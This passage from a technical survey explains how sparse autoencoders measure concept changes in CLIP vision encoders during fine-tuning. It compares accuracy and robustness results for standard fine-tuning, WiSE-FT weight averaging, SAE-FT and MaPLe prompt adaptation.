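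2. Replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much zero-shot accuracy falls in each domain. The fall can be large even at home: on Tiny-ImageNet, Chatzoudis and colleagues' reconstructions cost ViT-B/32 at least 20 points with an SAE fitted on that very dataset.
3. List the latents whose frequency changes most. Then recentre the activations, and look at the values from before the threshold, to see whether the moved average or the competition between latents explains the change.
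4. Name the important latents again using only the new images. Include images that activate a latent weakly, and images of the named concept that don't activate it at all.
5. Remove each important latent on the new images and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. A latent that mattered for photographs may have no effect on drawings.
6. Repeat the analysis with a second SAE that started from different random weights, and with an untrained one. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP's ViT-B/32, some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearly easier to interpret, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous.

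If an ImageNet SAE fails on another domain, it is better to train one SAE on images from all the domains together than a separate SAE for each. Photographs and drawings then share a dictionary, whereas with separate SAEs someone has to work out which latents correspond. Each domain still needs to make up a reasonable share of the training images, because of the risk seen with the bird photographs.

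## How does fine-tuning change the representations, and why does it cost robustness?

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained encoder further on one task, usually together with a linear classifier on top. When the task is ImageNet, CLIP gets better at classifying photographs and often worse at classifying paintings, toys and other renditions. Part of this loss comes from the new classifier and occurs even if the encoder is unchanged. The rest comes from changes to the encoder, and researchers can prevent most of the damage by keeping the fine-tuned encoder close to the original.

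### What fine-tuning gains and loses

For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, Morelli and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 71.3% and on ImageNet-A from 50.0% to 44.5%. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but effective robustness on V2 fell. The trend line from Recht and colleagues predicts 70.0% accuracy on V2 for a model with 81.3% on ImageNet. The fine-tuned encoder scores 71.7%, which is 1.7 points above the line, while the original was 6.3 points above it.

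The size of the loss depends heavily on how the training is done. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, fine-tuned the same encoder on ImageNet and lost more:

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
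|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned, reported by Morelli and colleagues | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 44.5% |
| Fine-tuned by Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuned by Kumar and colleagues | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% |

The three fine-tuned encoders are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so you can't predict their 19-point spread on ImageNet-R from their ImageNet scores. Wortsman and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the learning rate. A tenfold change moved ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy on shifted images by as much as 8 points.

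Newer encoders can lose even more robustness. When Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned a SigLIP 2 encoder of the same size, its accuracy rose 4.3 points on ImageNet but fell 16.6 points on ImageNet-R, from 91.7% to 75.1%.

Training a new classifier can reduce robustness even when the encoder doesn't change. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only a linear classifier, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 77.6% to 70.8%, more than half of the 12-point drop from full fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, training the classifier alone lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 13.1 for full fine-tuning. The trained classifier probably does worse because it learns whatever separates the classes in ImageNet's photographs, while the zero-shot classifier's text vectors come from captions for all kinds of pictures.

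### The feature-distortion argument

Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation for the part of the loss that does involve the encoder. They analysed a much simpler model, in which a matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and a classifier $v$ turns the features into a score, $v^{\top}Bx$. For one training image with the correct score $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

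$$2\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

Suppose a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training image $x$, as a property found only in drawings might be. Then $x^{\top}u = 0$, so training never changes the features $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions that occur in the training images. It also fits the classifier to these changed features, so the classifier gives wrong scores for the unchanged ones.

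In a small example, each input is a pair of numbers, and the correct score is twice their sum. The pretrained encoder adds the two numbers, so $B = (1, 1)$. Every training input is $(1, 0)$, and the classifier starts at zero.

| Method | $B$ | $v$ | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the classifier | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Train both together | (1.60, 1) | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

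Both methods score the training image correctly. Training only the classifier also gives the correct score of 2 for the unfamiliar input. Training $v$ and $B$ together fits the training image by changing both $v$ and the first entry of $B$, so $v$ ends up too small for the entry that didn't change.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the classifier first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the error is already zero after the first stage, so the second changes nothing. Stopping fine-tuning early is no substitute for training the classifier first. They prove that, in the linear model with good enough pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random or zero classifier does worse on shifted data at every point in training than training the classifier alone.

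Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy on shifted images. Training only the classifier averaged 66.2%, and training the classifier before fine-tuning the whole model averaged 68.9%. This last method was also the most accurate on unshifted images, at 85.7%. Full fine-tuning beat training only the classifier when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was slight, as the theory predicts.

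The evidence that distortion is the cause is weaker. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise animals, the features of familiar kinds of animal moved by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of unfamiliar kinds will move less, but in the idealised model the unfamiliar directions don't move at all, and here the gap is only 11%.

A bad starting classifier can't fully explain the loss either. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's own text-based classifier, which is already good, and their model still lost 12 points on ImageNet-R. This was much less than the 25 points lost in Kumar and colleagues' run, though other training settings also differed.

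### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a remedy that needs no change to the training. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the encoder as usual and then averages its weights $\theta_1$ with the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, ViT-B/16 scored 81.7% on ImageNet, 78.7% on ImageNet-R and 52.2% on ImageNet-A. It beat both the original and the fine-tuned encoder on these three test sets and on V2, Sketch and ObjectNet.

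Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a network no better than guessing. Here, though, the fine-tuned weights started from the original ones.

The reason the averaged model beats both the original and the fine-tuned model is clear only when fine-tuning has changed just the classifier. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the class scores, and each model tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Suppose the original model puts "lion" 4 points ahead of "dog" for a drawing, while the fine-tuned one puts "dog" 1 point ahead. The average puts "lion" ahead by 1.5. This argument doesn't strictly apply to a fully fine-tuned encoder, and Wortsman and colleagues leave the explanation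 open. The method has since spread to language models, for example in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025).

### How far do the embeddings move?

In May 2026, Morelli and colleagues measured how standard fine-tuning and WiSE-FT change the embeddings. They fitted a Top-k SAE with 2,048 latents, 16 active per image, to the original ViT-B/16's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, then applied the same SAE to the fine-tuned encoders.

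After standard fine-tuning, the encoder's CKA similarity with the original was 0.40. The SAE's FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The overlap in active latents was 0.19, so an image kept about 3 of its original 16. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned encoders, undid part of the change, with a CKA of 0.83, an FVU of 0.65 and an overlap of 0.43, or about 7 latents. Averaging the two encoders' embeddings instead gave a CKA of only 0.67 with the original, so WiSE-FT does more than mix their outputs.

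All of these measurements use ImageNet photographs, the kind of image the model was fine-tuned to classify. Fine-tuning may have moved the embeddings of drawings more or less than it moved the embeddings of these photographs.

### Lost concepts and moved concepts

Morelli and colleagues say that standard fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts. Neither the overlap figure nor the FVU can show that concepts were erased, because both also change when a concept moves to a new direction.

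An SAE could have three latents, for hens, trucks and teapots, whose directions are the three axes. One fine-tuned encoder might reverse every embedding, while another might give hens and trucks the same embedding.

| Encoder | Hen | Truck | Teapot | FVU | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 |
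| Hens and trucks merged | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.71 |

The FVU is 1.5 in both cases. But a new classifier could still separate all three classes perfectly using the reversed encoder's representations, while no classifier could tell the merged hens from the trucks. CKA distinguishes the two cases because reversing or rotating the whole space doesn't change its value.

The measured CKA is 0.40, so fine-tuning did more than rotate the representations. This doesn't prove that information was lost, because stretching some directions and shrinking others also lowers CKA, and a linear classifier can compensate for that.

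A more direct test is to train a new classifier on the fine-tuned embeddings. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, then trained new linear classifiers for textures, traffic signs, house numbers and two sets of satellite images. Average accuracy was only 2.9 points lower than with the original encoder. If the encoder that Morelli and colleagues measured is similar, most of the "erased" concepts are probably still encoded in another form. The loss was larger after fine-tuning on a narrow task, with a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on house numbers losing an average of 11.1 points on other datasets.

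This also fits the comparison by Crabbé and colleagues, in which fine-tuned encoders lost their outlier features and the texture concepts in their main direction but kept much of their effective robustness.

### Fine-tuning with a concept dictionary

Morelli and colleagues then used the SAE during fine-tuning, to control which concepts could change. Their method is called SAE-FT. Let $r^0$ and $r$ be an image's embeddings in the original and the current encoder, $s^0$ and $s$ the SAE's latent values for them, and $\Delta r$ and $\Delta s$ the differences. With $p$ latents in the dictionary, training minimises

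$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\left[\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k:\;s^0_k = 0} |s_k|\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The squared term penalises changes in the part of the embedding that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The sum penalises latents that are active now but were inactive for this image in the original encoder.

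The sum does not penalise making an already active latent stronger or weaker. Exactly 16 latents are active at a time, so one can drop out only if another takes its place, which the sum does penalise. The encoder therefore has to solve the task mostly by changing how strongly it expresses concepts it already found in the image. Users don't need the SAE after training, and it added about 5% to the computing time on ImageNet.

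For example, the original encoder classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. Its strongest latent was one for schooners, followed by one for pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the order reversed and the encoder classified the picture correctly. The schooner latent was still active, but weaker.

This example was hand-picked, but an average over ImageNet's test images shows the same pattern. Morelli and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each active latent's direction and the vector for the correct class, giving stronger latents more weight. The average rose from 0.058 in the original encoder to 0.086 after SAE-FT.

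### Does the dictionary matter?

To test whether the concepts themselves help, Morelli and colleagues also tried a plain L2 penalty, $\lambda\lVert\Delta r\rVert_2^2$, which keeps each embedding near its original position without using a dictionary. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a similar penalty in 2023, applied to several layers.

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets | CKA | FVU | Latent overlap |
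|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

*The shifted sets are V2, ImageNet-R, Sketch and ImageNet-A. The accuracies for standard fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from other groups' training runs, so they may not match the encoders behind the CKA, FVU and overlap figures exactly.*

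On these test sets, the dictionary makes almost no difference to accuracy. The gap between SAE-FT and the L2 penalty is 0.1 points, the same as the standard deviation across three SAE-FT runs. Raising $\lambda$ from 70 to 75 changes the SAE-FT average by the same amount. A penalty based on the 16 directions along which the embeddings vary most also reached 64.5%, although those directions were not chosen to represent concepts. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gain over direct penalties marginal and present finer control over individual concepts as its main advantage.

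A poorly chosen SAE dictionary can reduce accuracy under domain shift. Fitting the SAE with 32 active latents instead of 16, with all other settings unchanged, lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 78.5% to 72.0%, close to the result of standard fine-tuning. Retuning the penalties might recover some of the lost accuracy.

The WiSE-FT row doesn't fit well with the idea that robustness depends on preserving the original latents. WiSE-FT keeps fewer than half of them, and the old SAE fits its embeddings poorly, yet it is about as accurate on shifted images as the methods that keep most of the latents. Limiting the drift clearly helps, since both penalties target it directly and prevent most of the loss of robustness. But beyond some point, keeping more of the latents doesn't seem to improve robustness further.

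The dictionary may matter more when the original encoder is bad at the task. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from wildlife cameras, and the shifted test set comes from cameras in new places. Performance is measured by macro F1, which weights every species equally and has a maximum of 100. On the new cameras, the original encoder scored 11.0, standard fine-tuning 35.6, the L2 penalty 34.7 and SAE-FT 38.1.

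Morelli and colleagues' explanation is that an L2 penalty keeps every image near its original embedding, which was of little use, while SAE-FT lets the useful latents grow. This is plausible, but SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 across runs, and the pattern doesn't appear on FMoW, a satellite-image task that the original encoder also does badly on. SAE-FT and the L2 penalty both scored 42.8% there.

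WiSE-FT with equal weights scored 30.8 on iWildCam's new cameras, the lowest of the fine-tuned encoders just discussed. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the original encoder, which can't do the task, would explain the low score. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a 6.2-point gain over standard fine-tuning on the same dataset, but with a larger CLIP encoder.

### Adapting CLIP without changing its weights

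Lim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of a collapsing dictionary. They used PatchSAE to study MaPLe, a method that keeps CLIP's original weights fixed and adds a few learned tokens to the inputs of the image and text encoders and to their first layers. For each of 11 datasets, MaPLe had been trained on a few images from half of the classes. They compared which latents were active on many patches of each class before and after adaptation.

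| Dataset | High before and after | Newly high | No longer high | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Textures | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

*Average number of latents per class, for the classes used in training.*

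On flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with nearly the same latents. Lim and colleagues conclude that the adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The original CLIP may already represent a flower's colour and petal shape without linking that combination to the flower's name. MaPLe also adds tokens to the text encoder, so it can move the class vectors to match the concepts in the images.

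EuroSAT was the exception, with several latents specific to its classes becoming active only after adaptation. Satellite images differ greatly from ordinary photographs, and the ICML 2026 study of LoRA found that an old SAE also became less reliable as images became less like those in ImageNet.

Although MaPLe kept the same concepts, its improvement didn't always carry over to new classes. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.4% on the half of the flower classes it hadn't trained on, and from 62.4% to 55.8% on EuroSAT's other classes. A new mapping from concepts to classes can fit the training classes too closely even when the concepts are intact, as can a linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder.

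The two groups' results are compatible because they studied different kinds of training. MaPLe learns a few tokens from a small number of images, while standard fine-tuning adjusts every weight over ten passes through the full ImageNet training set. The measurements also differ. PatchSAE reads layer 11, whereas Morelli and colleagues examined the final embedding, and Crabbé and colleagues often found the sharpest change in the last layer. Lim and colleagues also counted a latent as new or gone only if it made a large jump in the ranking for a whole class, whereas any change in the 16 active latents of a single image lowers the overlap that Morelli and colleagues report.

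SAE-FT trains all of the encoder's weights, yet an image keeps about 12 of its 16 latents and mainly their strength changes, as with MaPLe. It also reaches 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.3% for standard fine-tuning, so standard fine-tuning replaces many more latents than the task requires. Lim and colleagues left full fine-tuning for future work. Running PatchSAE on a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, with the same layer and counting method, would show how much of the contrast between MaPLe and standard fine-tuning comes from the training and how much from the measurements.
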